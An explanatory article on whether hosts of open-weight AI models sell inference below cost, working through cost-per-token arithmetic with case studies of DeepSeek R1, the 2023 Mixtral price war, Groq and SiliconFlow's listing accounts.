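# Below-Cost Pricing of Open-Weight Model Inference APIs

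## What it means to sell a token below cost

Below-cost pricing of open-weight model inference means selling access to an open-weight AI model for less than the seller spends to run it. Anyone can download such a model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Running a model to answer requests (inference) takes expensive chips, so many users of the larger models buy access from a host, a company that runs the model on hardware it owns or rents. Hosts sell this access through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. All hosts of a given model start from the same file, so they compete mainly on price and quality of service.

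Hosts measure use in tokens, pieces of text a few characters long, and quote prices per million. They charge separately for input tokens, which the user sends, and output tokens, which the model generates. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its open-weight model R1 in January 2025 at $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens. Output is more expensive because the system processes all the input in parallel but generates output one token at a time, reading from memory for each, according to *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026). When a host serves many users at once, an output token costs up to about five times as much as an input token, according to *Minions* (2025).

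The dispute over whether such prices cover costs goes back to December 2023, when the research firm SemiAnalysis argued that hosts of the open-weight model Mixtral were selling at a loss. The answer matters to AI forecasters as well as hosts, because forecasters often treat a falling price per token as a sign of falling cost.

### The cost of a million tokens

The basic sum is short:

**cost per million tokens = hourly hardware cost ÷ millions of tokens produced per hour at full load × 1/utilisation**

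Utilisation is the share of a system's possible output that it actually produces for users. A server with eight GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, costs $16 an hour at a rent of $2 per GPU-hour. If it can produce 50 million output tokens an hour, a million tokens cost $0.32 at full load. At 40 percent utilisation they cost $0.80, because the host pays the same rent whether or not requests arrive.

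*Meta-Metrics and Best Practices for System-Level Inference Performance Benchmarking* (2025) applies the same calculation, without the utilisation term, to measured throughput at $5.50 an hour per Nvidia H100 GPU. The resulting cost varied greatly with the number of simultaneous requests. For the model tested, two or four GPUs made economic sense, but eight did so only if the host had heavy, steady traffic.

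The number of requests that a system processes together is its batch size, and it matters so much because of how the chips work. To produce the next token, a GPU has to read the model's parameters from memory. One reading serves every request in the batch. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives the simplest case, a single GPU with short requests:

**GPU-seconds per token = the larger of pN/(bB) and 2N/C**

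Here N is the number of parameters, p the bytes per parameter, b the batch size, B the bytes the chip can read per second and C the arithmetic operations it can do per second. The term pN/(bB) is the time spent reading parameters, which is divided across the batch, while 2N/C is the time spent on arithmetic for each token, which stays the same at any batch size. Cost per token therefore falls as the batch grows, until the two terms are equal at b = pC/(2B), or about 300 with Erdil's figures for an H100. A model with 70 billion parameters at one byte each, on an H100 at $2 an hour, would cost nearly $12 per million tokens for a single user, about $0.12 in a batch of 100 and about $0.04 in a batch of 300. These are idealised minimums, but the nearly three hundredfold fall in cost is central to the economics of the business.

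In this simplified case, a larger batch doesn't slow any request until the batch size passes 300. Real systems slow down sooner, because the chip must also read each request's stored record of the text so far at every step, and because a large model spans several chips, which exchange more data as the batch grows. Patel and colleagues compare large and small batches to a city bus and a race car, since the bus makes many stops but splits its cost among many riders.

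A token costs more to produce when the host serves it faster. In SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · 每美元性能* ("performance per dollar"), which uses chip costs from July 2026, a million R1 tokens on Nvidia's GB200 system cost $0.06 when each user receives 85 tokens a second, $0.29 at 152 and $1.78 at 219. The same model on the same hardware can thus cost about thirty times as much per token at the higher speed. For this reason Zhou, Kourabi and Patel (2025), in *DeepSeek Debrief*, treat price per token as the result of a host's choices about how long users wait for the first token, how fast the rest arrive and how much text the model can take in.

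Like Mixtral, R1 is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its parts, called experts. That saves arithmetic but raises the batch size a host needs. R1 uses 8 of 256 experts in each layer, so a batch of 320 requests gives each expert only ten tokens on average, yet the system still has to read nearly the whole model from memory. A host with little traffic has only a few users to share the cost of that reading.

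### Three costs and one price

Suppose the $16 server is 40 percent busy and produces 20 million output tokens an hour. At least three figures could reasonably be called its cost per million tokens.

- **Marginal cost** is what one more token adds to bills the host must pay anyway. While the batch has room, that is little more than electricity, say $0.02 per million.
- **Average serving cost** spreads the whole $16, idle time included, over the 20 million tokens: $0.80.
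- **Full cost** adds staff and research. If these come to another $12 an hour for each server, it is $1.40.

If competition pushes the price down to $0.50, the host takes in $10 an hour and loses $6 on serving, or $18 once it counts staff and research. It would lose more by turning customers away, because it would still owe the $16. A host with a long lease can therefore keep selling below average serving cost until the lease ends, even if it has no strategic reason to. At the same price, it would break even on serving if utilisation rose to 64 percent.

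Marginal cost also changes with the hour. In February 2025, DeepSeek cut its API prices between 00:30 and 08:30 Beijing time by 75 percent for R1 and 50 percent for V3, its cheaper general-purpose model, according to The News International's *Chinese AI DeepSeek cuts off-peak pricing for developers by up to 75%*. Such a discount makes sense when machines would otherwise do less valuable work. When every machine is full, serving one more token requires adding a machine or letting down another customer. Earlier that month, a server shortage had led DeepSeek to stop accepting new API payments, according to Ning (2025), in *DeepSeek Halts API Service as Chinese Developer of Hit Chatbot Runs Out*. By August 2026, DeepSeek had set separate peak and off-peak prices. Rai (2026), in *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times*, reported that the price of its V4-Flash model rose from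 $0.28 to $1.32 per million output tokens at peak hours, and to half the new peak price off-peak.

The closest measure of average serving cost in company accounts is gross margin, which is revenue minus the direct cost of providing the service, divided by revenue. A negative gross margin means that prices do not cover the cost of serving. China AI Dispatch's *The Toll Booth* reports that the main product of SiliconFlow, a Chinese host, had a gross margin of −119 percent when the company filed to go public. Pricing below average serving cost is the most useful sense of "below cost", and the one to assume when no other is specified. In this sense, a company with a positive gross margin is not selling tokens below cost, even if it loses money after paying its researchers.

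A low price is weak evidence that a host is selling at a loss. Better software or fuller batches reduce the cost per token, so one host can profit at a price that would lose money for another. Outsiders can see the price but have to estimate the cost.

A loss leader is a product that a company deliberately sells at a loss to win customers for later or other sales. The host with the unexpired lease is not doing this, but some Chinese hosts of R1 may have been. An industry expert quoted in TMTPost's *Tech Giants Incur Hefty Loss by Integrating DeepSeek* said that revenue in this business comes mainly from projects for large companies and less from direct API calls. A loss leader and a leftover lease can produce the same price and gross margin, but they differ in how long the price is likely to last.

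A cheap host may also be selling a worse product. Erdil lists quantisation, storing a model's numbers at lower precision, as one of the main ways hosts cut costs. It reduces how much memory the chips must read, but it may also make the answers worse. Two hosts that list the same model name at different prices may therefore be selling different products, and the cheaper one need not be losing money.

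### DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025

DeepSeek's *Day 6*, a post on the code-sharing site GitHub, provides an unusually good test of these definitions. It gives figures for the company's R1 and V3 services from noon on 27 February 2025 to noon on 28 February. Together, the two models occupied an average of 226.75 servers, each with eight Nvidia H800 GPUs. At an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour, the servers cost $87,072 for the day. They took in 608 billion input tokens and produced 168 billion output tokens. At R1's list prices, with a reduced rate of $0.14 per million for the 342 billion input tokens whose processing the system had already stored, these tokens would have brought in $562,027.

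DeepSeek described the result as a cost profit margin of 545 percent, which is its profit of $474,955 divided by its cost of $87,072. Other companies report gross margin, which divides profit by revenue and can never exceed 100 percent. DeepSeek's gross margin on the same figures was about 85 percent.

The post also gives throughput per server as 14,800 output tokens or 73,700 input tokens a second. At $16 an hour, that is about $0.30 per million output tokens and $0.06 per million input tokens. At these rates, the day's traffic would require almost exactly 226.75 servers, so the rates must be averages that already include slack time. R1's output price was therefore about seven times its average serving cost.

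Degraded quality does not explain the low cost, since DeepSeek reported serving the models at the same precision it had used in training. Slow service explains part of it. Users received only 20 to 22 tokens a second, and in May 2025 Zhou and colleagues found that users also waited many seconds for the first token. They interpreted this as DeepSeek batching requests very heavily to keep its scarce chips for research. Erdil estimates that a faster service, at 116 tokens a second, would cost $1.10 per million tokens, which is still half of R1's output price. That estimate is for V3, which has the same architecture as R1, running on H100s at the same $2 rent.

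Actual revenue was, in DeepSeek's words, "substantially lower" than $562,027, and the company gave three reasons: V3 was priced below R1, web and app use was free, and the night discounts applied automatically. Of these, only the free use could have pushed DeepSeek's serving into loss. V3's regular prices were half of R1's, according to uSMART's *算力吃緊!DeepSeek已暫停API服務充值* (2025), a market report on the server shortage. With the night discount, either model cost a quarter of R1's daytime rate. If every token that day had sold at that lowest rate, revenue would still have been about $140,000, well above the hardware bill.

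DeepSeek's revenue probably fell short of its hardware costs. The research firm Sacra estimates that revenue at about $7 million for all of 2025, or some $19,000 a day. If the February day was at all typical, that is less than a quarter of the daily hardware cost. DeepSeek seems to have sold its paid tokens far above serving cost while giving most of its tokens away. This calculation excludes the cost of staff, research and model training.

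DeepSeek may have set the high margin deliberately. The newsletter writer Linas describes a transcript in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gives a rule for pricing tokens: the hardware should earn back its purchase price in ten months. Servers that last three to five years would then earn 3.6 to 6 times their purchase price. DeepSeek has not confirmed that the transcript is authentic.

### The host that gave up

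On 1 March 2025, the weekend of DeepSeek's post, the Beijing company Luchen Technology announced that it would shut down its paid R1 service within a week. It gave no reason, but TechNode reported that insiders blamed high running costs. Luchen's founder, You Yang, had argued soon after R1's release that anyone hosting the model at DeepSeek's price of 16 yuan ($2.19) per million output tokens would lose a lot of money.

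unwire.hk (2025) reports his sums in Chinese. A host that produces 100 billion output tokens a day takes in 48 million yuan a month. It needs about 4,000 machines with H800 chips, which cost 450 million yuan a month, so it loses about 400 million. TMTPost's English report has a cost of 4.5 billion yuan and a loss of 4 billion for the same traffic. Those figures are ten times too large: 100 billion tokens at 16 yuan per million bring in 1.6 million yuan a day, and only the smaller cost and loss fit that revenue.

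You's example was hypothetical. Luchen's 2024 revenue was 77 million yuan, according to cnyes, and its R1 service ran on Huawei chips. But the host in his example and DeepSeek's actual service ran the same model on the same type of GPU, so comparing them can show where they differ. The comparison below assumes eight GPUs per machine in both cases and, as You did, assigns the entire hardware cost to output tokens.

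| | DeepSeek, one day in February 2025 | You Yang's hypothetical host |
|---|---|---|
| Output tokens per day | 168 billion | 100 billion |
| Machines | 226.75 | about 4,000 |
| Output tokens per second per machine | about 8,600 | about 290 |
| Hardware cost per GPU-hour | $2.00 | about $2.70 |
| Hardware cost per million output tokens | $0.52 | about $20.50 |

The price of $2.19 lies between the two costs, which differ by a factor of about 40. More expensive hardware accounts for a factor of 1.3. The remaining factor of 30 is the difference in output per machine, most of which must come from scale and software. R1 has 671 billion parameters, too many to fit in the memory of one eight-GPU H800 machine even at one byte each. To generate output, DeepSeek spread the experts over groups of 18 machines, so each GPU held only a few experts and had room for many users' requests. At DeepSeek's reported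 speeds, each of those machines was serving about 700 requests at once, while Luchen and Huawei advertised nearly 200 simultaneous users for a whole cluster. DeepSeek had published many of its software components that week, but outside hosts still struggled to match its costs, according to unwire.hk.

You's objection to the 545 percent figure was that DeepSeek relied on its own app and website to keep its machines busy, whereas a stable API service has to hold five times the computing power in reserve. He was right that idle capacity raises costs. DeepSeek moved servers to research at night; otherwise it would have paid for its peak of 278 servers around the clock, 23 percent more. But even the reserve he described would not have produced a loss. Five times the hardware would have cost about $435,000 for the day, and six times, if he meant five on top of the original, about $522,000. Both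 are less than the $562,027 in revenue at R1's list prices. A host with DeepSeek's software could therefore have covered the cost of You's idle capacity at those prices, but only narrowly, and not with a night discount. At the throughput in You's own example, a host would have lost money even with every machine busy.

That throughput did not stay typical for long. Zhou and colleagues found that by May 2025 other hosts were selling R1 at DeepSeek's price with much shorter waits. Those hosts may also have been selling at a loss, so their prices don't prove that their costs had fallen. SemiAnalysis' 2026 measurements are better evidence. They put the cost at $0.06 per million tokens, on newer chips and at lower precision, with each user served four times as fast as DeepSeek's were.

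## SemiAnalysis's argument about Mixtral, premise by premise

Mixtral 8x7B is a mixture-of-experts model from the French company Mistral. *Mixtral of experts* (Mistral AI, 2023) presented it on 11 December as the strongest open-weight model with a permissive licence. Its natural competitor was OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which cost $1.00 per million input tokens and $2.00 per million output tokens. Mistral charged slightly less for its own Mixtral service, and within days other hosts were undercutting Mistral.

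*Inference Race To The Bottom* (Patel and Nishball, 2023), published by SemiAnalysis on 18 December, listed the competing prices and concluded that all these services were losing money. The last column below uses the article's assumptions to calculate a break-even rate, which is how many output tokens a pair of H100 GPUs must produce each second to earn back $3.90 an hour if the host earns nothing from input.

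| Company | Input price per million | Output price per million | Break-even output, tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | $0.65 | $1.96 | 550 |
| Fireworks | $0.40 | $1.60 | 680 |
| Together | free (disputed) | $0.60 | 1,800 |
| Perplexity | $0.14 | $0.56 | 1,930 |
| neets.ai | not listed | $0.55 | 1,970 |
| Anyscale | not listed | $0.50 | 2,170 |
| DeepInfra | not listed | $0.27 | 4,010 |
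| OpenRouter | free | free | none is enough |

Patel and Nishball assumed that a host rents two H100s at $1.95 an hour each and keeps them busy around the clock. Memory bandwidth limits the chips' output. A larger batch lets more requests share each read from memory, but in a mixture-of-experts model it also makes the chips read more experts. Patel and Nishball argued that Mistral could barely cover its costs under these assumptions even with a large batch, and that its API responded too quickly for its batches to be that large. They concluded that Mistral was probably selling a loss leader, and that the startups charging less were spending venture capital to win customers. The detailed cost tables are behind a paywall, so readers without a subscription have to reconstruct the calculations from the premises.

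### Two GPUs at $3.90 an hour

The assumed rent of $1.95 an hour for each H100 was favorable to the hosts. H100s rented for $8 an hour in 2023 and for less than $2 by October 2024, according to *$2 H100s* (Cheah, 2024). Hosts that owned their chips or had long contracts may have paid much less than $8, but at that rate a pair would have to produce about 2,300 tokens a second to break even at Mistral's price.

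The assumption of constant load was even more generous. In the January 2024 Latent Space podcast episode *The Four Wars of the AI Stack*, one presenter put very good utilisation at 60 percent and average utilisation at 30 to 40 percent. A pair of H100s that is busy 40 percent of the time must produce about 1,400 tokens a second at full load to break even at Mistral's price, 4,500 at Together's and 10,000 at DeepInfra's.

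Patel and Nishball also considered the older A100 chip, which offered about 32 percent more memory bandwidth per dollar. If bandwidth is the only limit, that cuts the cost of a token by about a quarter. This could bring a host that was slightly short of break-even up to it, but a host selling at half its cost would still lose money.

### How far batching lowers the cost

The dispute depends on how many tokens the two chips can produce. Mixtral has 46.7 billion parameters but uses only 12.9 billion for any one token, because each layer sends the token to two of its eight experts. When serving a single user, the chips read only those 12.9 billion. Baseten's *Faster Mixtral inference with TensorRT-LLM and quantization*, a post by another host, notes that this advantage disappears in a batch, because different requests need different experts.

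A simple calculation shows how quickly that happens. If tokens choose experts evenly and independently, each token misses a given expert with probability 3/4. For a batch of b requests,

**share of experts read = 1 − (3/4)^b**

The share is 25 percent for one request, 90 percent for eight and 99 percent for sixteen. The next table combines these shares with the memory-reading formula from the previous section. It assumes two H100s, each reading about 3.35 trillion bytes a second, with the model stored at its original 16 bits per parameter. The speeds are upper limits and the costs lower limits, because the calculation leaves out processing input, reading each request's stored text and passing data between chips.

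| Batch size | Parameters read per step | Tokens per second, each user | Tokens per second, total | Cost per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.9 billion | 260 | 260 | $4.17 |
| 4 | 32 billion | 103 | 410 | $2.62 |
| 8 | 42 billion | 79 | 640 | $1.71 |
| 16 | 46 billion | 72 | 1,160 | $0.93 |
| 32 | 46.7 billion | 72 | 2,300 | $0.47 |
| 64 | 46.7 billion | 72 | 4,600 | $0.24 |

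Patel and Nishball were right that batching helps Mixtral less at first. Going from one request to sixteen cuts the cost per token by a factor of about 4.5, compared with nearly 16 for a model without experts. But at sixteen requests the chips already read nearly all the weights, so each further doubling of the batch halves the cost again. This continues to larger batches than in an ordinary model of the same size, because each token needs arithmetic for only 12.9 billion parameters. On the earlier H100 figures, arithmetic becomes the limit at a batch of about 1,100 for Mixtral and about 300 for a model that uses all its parameters. The expert structure therefore does not rule out a low price.

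Real systems fall well short of these limits, and in December 2023 the software was immature. Baseten's first setup, with the open-source program vLLM on two A100s, gave a single user about 23 tokens a second. Switching to other software raised that to 75. Patel and Nishball based their estimates on the most advanced hosts' custom software, which they thought was better than Mistral's.

NVIDIA later tested Mixtral on two H100s with its improved 2024 software, at 8 bits per parameter. The pair completed 38.4 requests a second, with an average of 573 input tokens and 50 output tokens each. That is about 1,920 output tokens a second, spread across about 31 requests at a time, with each user receiving more than 60 tokens a second. At $3.90 an hour, this output is just above the break-even rate at Together's price of $0.60 per million tokens, but less than half the break-even rate at DeepInfra's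 $0.27. With no limit on waiting time and a batch of 1,024, the pair produced nearly 21,000 tokens a second, or about $0.05 per million, although each request would then advance at only about 20 tokens a second. NVIDIA was testing its own product under steady load, months after the price war.

Latent Space separately estimated a break-even price of $0.51. It assumed a batch of 16, 100 tokens a second for each user and 50 percent utilisation, or 800 tokens a second overall. At that rate, a price of $0.51 brings in only $1.47 an hour, less than SemiAnalysis's figure for renting a single H100. At $3.90 an hour, the same inputs give a break-even price of about $1.35. The assumed speed is also higher than two H100s could reach with the 16-bit model and a batch of 16, unless the host used another technique to speed up generation. The presenter called the inputs very favourable and thought the real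 cost was closer to $0.75. He also noted that Perplexity charged $0.56 and, in his view, did not want to lose money on a sideline. That is a guess about the company's motives, so the $0.51 figure adds little independent support to the claim that hosts charging less were selling at a loss.

### What response speed reveals

Outsiders cannot see a host's batch size, so Patel and Nishball inferred it from speed. They tested Together's service for several days and got up to about 170 tokens a second on long, predictable text. When they raised the temperature, a setting that makes the output more random, it fell to about 80 tokens a second.

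The inference is somewhat persuasive. In the table above, a user can receive 80 tokens a second only if the batch is no larger than about eight, and at that size a million tokens cost at least $1.71. This trade-off between speed and cost still affects what hosts sell. According to mlechner's *The Economics of LLM Inference*, many now offer a cheap, heavily batched service at perhaps 30 to 80 tokens a second and a more expensive one above 100.

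But speed depends on more than batch size. Patel and Nishball themselves concluded that Together was using speculative decoding, in which a small, fast model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them in one pass. This gives each user more tokens per step without a smaller batch. The large model accepts more of the drafted tokens when the text is predictable, which explains the gap between 170 and 80. Patel and Nishball pointed out that speculative decoding works less well for Mixtral, because the drafted tokens are routed to additional experts. This drawback matters most in small batches, since a batch of sixteen or more already uses nearly all the experts.

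A host can also spread the model over more chips. Eight H100s at $1.95 cost $15.60 an hour and would have to produce 7,200 tokens a second to break even at $0.60. Serving 90 users at 80 tokens a second each would be enough, and reading the parameters would take less than 30 percent of the chips' combined memory bandwidth. It is less clear whether hosts could manage this in December 2023. SemiAnalysis later put the top speed of eight H100s at about 280 tokens a second per user without speculative decoding. That is roughly a quarter of what bandwidth alone would allow for a single user, so communication between chips evidently took a lot of time. Still, a fast response does not prove that a batch was small or that a host was losing money.

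### Together's reply

Vipul Ved Prakash, Together's chief executive, answered SemiAnalysis in early 2024 in Latent Space's *Cloud Intelligence at the speed of 5000 tok/s*. His most specific objection was that the analysis treated input tokens as free. Patel and Nishball had listed Together's price as $0.60 for output and nothing for input. Together AI's launch announcement, *Can you feel the MoE?* (2023), gives a single price of $0.0006 per thousand tokens and does not say that input is free.

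The error could change the result completely. If a user sends r input tokens for every output token,

**revenue per output token = output price + r × input price**

Applying Together's price to both input and output tokens lowers the break-even rate from 1,800 output tokens a second to 900 when r is 1, and to 450 when r is 3. Requests that include long documents have much higher ratios. In NVIDIA's test, r was more than 11. At $0.60 for all tokens, that traffic would bring in about $52 an hour, compared with $4 from output alone. The measured throughput already includes the work of processing the input. Even at $0.27 for all tokens, the traffic would bring in $23 an hour, so a host could leave its chips idle most of the time and still cover $3.90 an hour.

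That example favors the hosts because it combines very short answers with 8-bit parameters and later software. It also barely changes the case against Mistral, since the SemiAnalysis list did include Mistral's input price. But for Together, the mistake is too large for the published argument to establish a loss.

Prakash also said that Together combined about 50 techniques to speed up inference, and that outsiders could not estimate the result from memory bandwidth. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but private software can make a large difference. Fireworks AI ran its own comparison after the price war and reported 5.6 times the throughput of vLLM for Mixtral at 8 bits on eight H100s.

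His last point, that nobody can sell at a loss for very long, is less convincing. Renting a hundred pairs of H100s for a year at $1.95 per GPU-hour costs about $3.4 million, and Together raised about $100 million in November 2023, so it could have given Mixtral away for years. The argument is stronger against a permanent subsidy across a host's whole business, because the losses would grow with sales.

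### A cheaper version of the same model

SemiAnalysis's calculations assume the unmodified model, but some hosts were probably selling a modified one. At 16 bits, Mixtral takes up about 94 GB, so it needs two 80 GB GPUs. Baseten quantised the parameters to 8 bits, which let the model fit on one A100 and halved the hardware cost. The model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts real text, rose by only 0.08 percent. Red Hat (2024) ran tests that included Mixtral on two H100s and found that 8-bit storage could increase throughput up to threefold when the saved memory allowed larger batches.

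Patel and Nishball expected careful 8-bit quantisation to work but doubted that 4-bit integers would. They accused some of the cheapest hosts of quantising carelessly and said that the answers were visibly worse than the 16-bit model's. Perplexity is too coarse a test to catch all such damage, so Baseten's result does not rule it out at other hosts. If the accusation is true, a host charging $0.27 may have been profiting from an inferior product.

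### The revision of February 2024

Two months later, SemiAnalysis withdrew much of the original claim. In December it had said that every Mixtral service was losing money, but *Groq Inference Tokenomics* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) said only that "many firms" were. Patel and Nishball believed that Mistral, Together and Fireworks were breaking even or making a slight profit. Together's listed price was $0.60, a level at which SemiAnalysis had seen almost no way to make money in December. Software may have improved in the meantime, or the first estimate may have been too harsh.

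According to the revision, a host serving the 16-bit model needed a batch of at least 64 to make a profit. That fits the idealised table. If a real system reaches half the theoretical output, a batch of 64 costs about $0.47 per million tokens, which is below Together's, Perplexity's and Anyscale's prices but well above DeepInfra's. Keeping the batch at 64 means generating about 200 million output tokens a day on each pair of GPUs. At $0.60 per million, that brings in about $119 a day, against $94 in rent. A host with a third of the traffic would earn less than half its rent, unless it also charged for input.

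SemiAnalysis's argument is sound only under certain conditions. In early 2024, a host that sold the unmodified model for around $0.50, with modest traffic and little income from input, was very likely selling below its average serving cost, but a host with heavy traffic could profit at the same price. OpenRouter's free offer did not cover its costs, though its usage limits were so strict that it was closer to a trial.

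Patel and Nishball still accused the remaining hosts of either lying about quantisation or burning investors' money to acquire customers. Among the GPU hosts, the accusation fits DeepInfra most clearly, since at $0.27 even a batch of 64 would probably have lost money on output. But the two explanations have opposite implications for cost, and neither the prices nor the size of the gap between hosts is enough to tell which is right. *Observations About LLM Inference Pricing*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, found a similar spread long after the price war, with hosts of the open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B charging from $0.90 to $9.50.

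The cheap hosts' later decisions hint that they had been selling below cost. Inworld, a reseller, has since listed DeepInfra's Mixtral at $0.54 for both input and output, double the output price of December 2023, even though renting an H100 had become much cheaper. The old price may have been subsidized, but demand for the ageing model may equally have fallen until DeepInfra could no longer fill its batches. Anyscale stopped selling shared, pay-per-token access to models in August 2024, according to *Chat*, a page of its documentation. An unprofitable service would explain that decision, but companies drop profitable products too.

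### Groq at $0.27

Groq, a startup that designs its own chips, is the hardest case to judge. In early 2024 it offered Mixtral at up to four times the speed of other services and matched the lowest price, $0.27. The usual explanation for a low price is that the host serves users slowly in large batches, but Groq was doing the opposite.

Groq's costs also differed from those of a GPU host. A Groq chip has no external memory and holds only 230 MB, so Groq had to connect 576 chips in 72 servers to store a model that fits on two H100s. But the chips avoid the slow reads from external memory that make small batches so expensive on a GPU. Each chip was also cheap to make, because it needed no expensive external memory and Groq paid less for silicon wafers. Patel and Nishball estimated that Groq paid less than $6,000 per wafer, compared with about $16,000 for those used for H100s.

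SemiAnalysis concluded that Groq's design was competitive with GPUs for very fast service. For cheap, heavily batched service, it estimated that GPUs delivered about ten times as much output per dollar of components. Groq was therefore selling very fast service at the price of batched service. According to SemiAnalysis, other hosts at the time saw no market for fast responses at ten times the normal price.

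Groq would need high throughput just to cover its electricity. If each chip, with its share of the server, drew 200 watts, the system would use 115 kilowatts, which costs $11.50 an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. To cover that from output priced at $0.27 per million tokens, Groq would have to produce nearly 12,000 tokens a second, enough for 30 users at 400 tokens a second each, before paying for any of the 72 servers. This calculation does not prove that Groq loses money, because income from input tokens would lower the requirement and Groq might meet it by using the system more fully.

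Groq did have a reason to accept a loss, because it was trying to raise money. Patel and Nishball asked whether the price was a subsidy meant to generate excitement. A demonstration that attracts investors can be worth more than the money lost on the tokens. Groq eventually made far more from its technology than it could have made from Mixtral. According to CloudZero, Nvidia agreed to a $20 billion licensing deal with the company in December 2025.

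## What hosts' accounts show about their margins

In June 2026, two Chinese hosts, SiliconFlow and PPLabs, applied to list their shares in Hong Kong, which required them to publish their revenue and costs. Both spent more on serving AI customers in 2025 than those customers paid. The best-known American hosts are private, and outsiders estimate their gross margins at near 50 percent.

### What a gross margin can prove

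A negative gross margin proves that a host sold tokens below average serving cost only if all the revenue comes from tokens and the costs cover the computing that produced those tokens and nothing else. Published margins rarely meet these conditions, because most hosts also rent out GPUs or install software on customers' own machines:

**company margin = sum of (share of revenue × margin) for each line of business**

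A host that earns half its revenue from tokens at a −50 percent margin and half from software at an 80 percent margin reports an overall margin of 15 percent.

Free credits can distort gross margin in either direction. If a host books the computing behind free use as marketing, that cost is left out of gross margin, but booking it as a cost of revenue can make the margin negative even when every paid token sells above cost.

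A host that loses money because its chips sit idle may still charge enough to cover its costs once the chips fill up. A host's margin is an average over a whole year and every model it offers, so a host with a healthy margin could be selling one popular model at a loss.

### SiliconFlow's 2025 accounts

SiliconFlow, founded in August 2023, runs other companies' open-weight models on leased chips. Its public cloud business sells tokens from shared machines and reserves machines for single customers, which it calls dedicated instances. It also installs its software in customers' data centres. Its listing application, filed on 30 June 2026, gives these figures for 2025. The last row adds the cost of free use that the company books as marketing.

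| | Revenue, million yuan | Cost, million yuan | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public cloud | 29.3 | 64.1 | −119% |
| Private installations | 26.1 | 4.6 | +82.5% |
| Whole company | 55.3 | 68.6 | −24% |
| Public cloud, with free use by people who had never paid | 29.3 | 118.3 | −304% |

PwC's *Accountant's Report on Historical Financial Information*, attached to the application in draft, has the same company totals.

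SiliconFlow's −24 percent margin is for the whole company, and nearly half of its revenue came from private installations, which run on the customer's hardware. On its public cloud, it spent 2.19 yuan for each yuan of revenue. Both 经济参考报's *硅基流动背负亏损冲刺港股IPO* (2026) and Cheng, in *Surging users, widening losses, and leased compute*, mistakenly apply the company-wide ratio to token sales, concluding that SiliconFlow spent 1.24 yuan for every yuan of tokens it sold.

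Even the public cloud figure probably overstates the margin on shared tokens. Shared token sales brought in 14.3 million yuan and dedicated instances 15.0 million. SiliconFlow states that dedicated instances have the higher margin, so the margin on shared tokens must have been below the public cloud's −119 percent. If dedicated instances broke even, shared tokens cost SiliconFlow about 3.4 yuan for each yuan of revenue.

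In 2025, one corporate group bought 7.1 million yuan of services from SiliconFlow, mainly private installations, and sold it 12.6 million yuan of computing. These deals make it harder to compare SiliconFlow's margins on cloud services and installations. If such a partner overpaid for software and overcharged for computing by the same amount, installations would look more profitable and the cloud less so, with no change in total profit. SiliconFlow's directors say the deals were independent of each other and on normal commercial terms.

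### Free use and idle chips

Leased computing made up 87 percent of SiliconFlow's cost of revenue. The rest went mostly to staff who deliver the service and fees for technical support. But cost of revenue included only 59.6 million yuan of the company's total computing bill of about 159 million. The company booked another 54.2 million as marketing and 45.2 million as research.

The marketing portion paid for vouchers that gave new users free tokens. When a user redeems a voucher, SiliconFlow records no revenue. It books the computing cost as marketing if the user has never paid, and as cost of revenue if the user is a paying customer. The −119 percent margin therefore excludes most of the free use but includes an undisclosed amount by paying customers.

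The vouchers were expensive compared with what users went on to spend. About 5.5 million people used the shared service in 2025, and the 716,000 who bought something spent an average of 20 yuan (about $3) that year. SiliconFlow spent roughly 11 yuan on free computing for each active user who bought nothing.

Counting the vouchers also makes the improvement in margins smaller. The cost of each yuan of public cloud revenue fell from 3.72 yuan in 2024 to 2.19 in 2025 without the vouchers, but only from 4.59 to 4.04 with them.

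SiliconFlow's accounts also allow a rough estimate of its cost per token. Frost & Sullivan, a consultancy that SiliconFlow hired, put China's token use in 2025 at 2,426 trillion and SiliconFlow's share at 1.5 percent, or about 36 trillion. Dividing SiliconFlow's public cloud revenue and cost by that volume gives revenue of 0.80 yuan and a cost of 3.25 yuan (a little under $0.50) per million tokens, including free tokens. On the day in February 2025 for which DeepSeek published figures, its hardware cost was about $0.11 per million input and output tokens combined. The two companies ran different models on different chips, so the fourfold gap is only approximate. At DeepSeek's cost per token, SiliconFlow's revenue would have roughly covered the cost of all its tokens, including the free ones.

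SiliconFlow blames its negative margin largely on computing that it leased before demand had caught up. It does not give a utilisation figure, but the accounts limit how much idle time can explain. If leasing costs are fixed and revenue rises in proportion to use,

**break-even utilisation = current utilisation × cost of revenue ÷ revenue**

For SiliconFlow's public cloud, the last ratio is 2.19, so utilisation would have had to rise by that factor for higher utilisation alone to close the gap. That was possible only if utilisation was below 46 percent, which it may have been, since PPLabs puts the industry average at 40 to 50 percent. Starting from that average, SiliconFlow would have needed 88 to 110 percent utilisation to break even, so it would also have had to cut its costs or raise its prices.

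### How SiliconFlow expects to reach profit

SiliconFlow has mostly rented computing at short notice and plans to move to cheaper long-term contracts and Chinese-made chips. It also plans to hand out fewer vouchers and to sell idle night-time capacity to universities and companies whose work can wait.

SiliconFlow hopes to move large customers from paying per token on shared machines to renting dedicated instances. One customer that switched cut its costs by more than half, partly because the system could reuse stored processing for over 90 percent of its input. SiliconFlow can earn more from such a customer despite the lower bill, because the fixed fee also covers the time when the reserved machines are idle.

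This makes SiliconFlow's shared tokens an unusually well-documented loss leader. The company says it offers them at competitive rates to drive adoption, and that in its public cloud business it "strategically prioritized market share, user acquisition and ecosystem building over immediate profitability." SiliconFlow has reason to describe its losses as a strategy if it wants investors to see them as temporary. But the 82.5 percent margin on installations is consistent with a plan to win users with cheap tokens and then sell them something more profitable.

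As part of its plan, SiliconFlow also wants some of the suppliers that rent it chips to accept a share of revenue or a usage-based fee instead of fixed rent. This could improve its margin without lowering the cost of producing tokens, because those suppliers would bear the cost of idle time. SiliconFlow could then report a positive gross margin while a supplier lost money on the same tokens.

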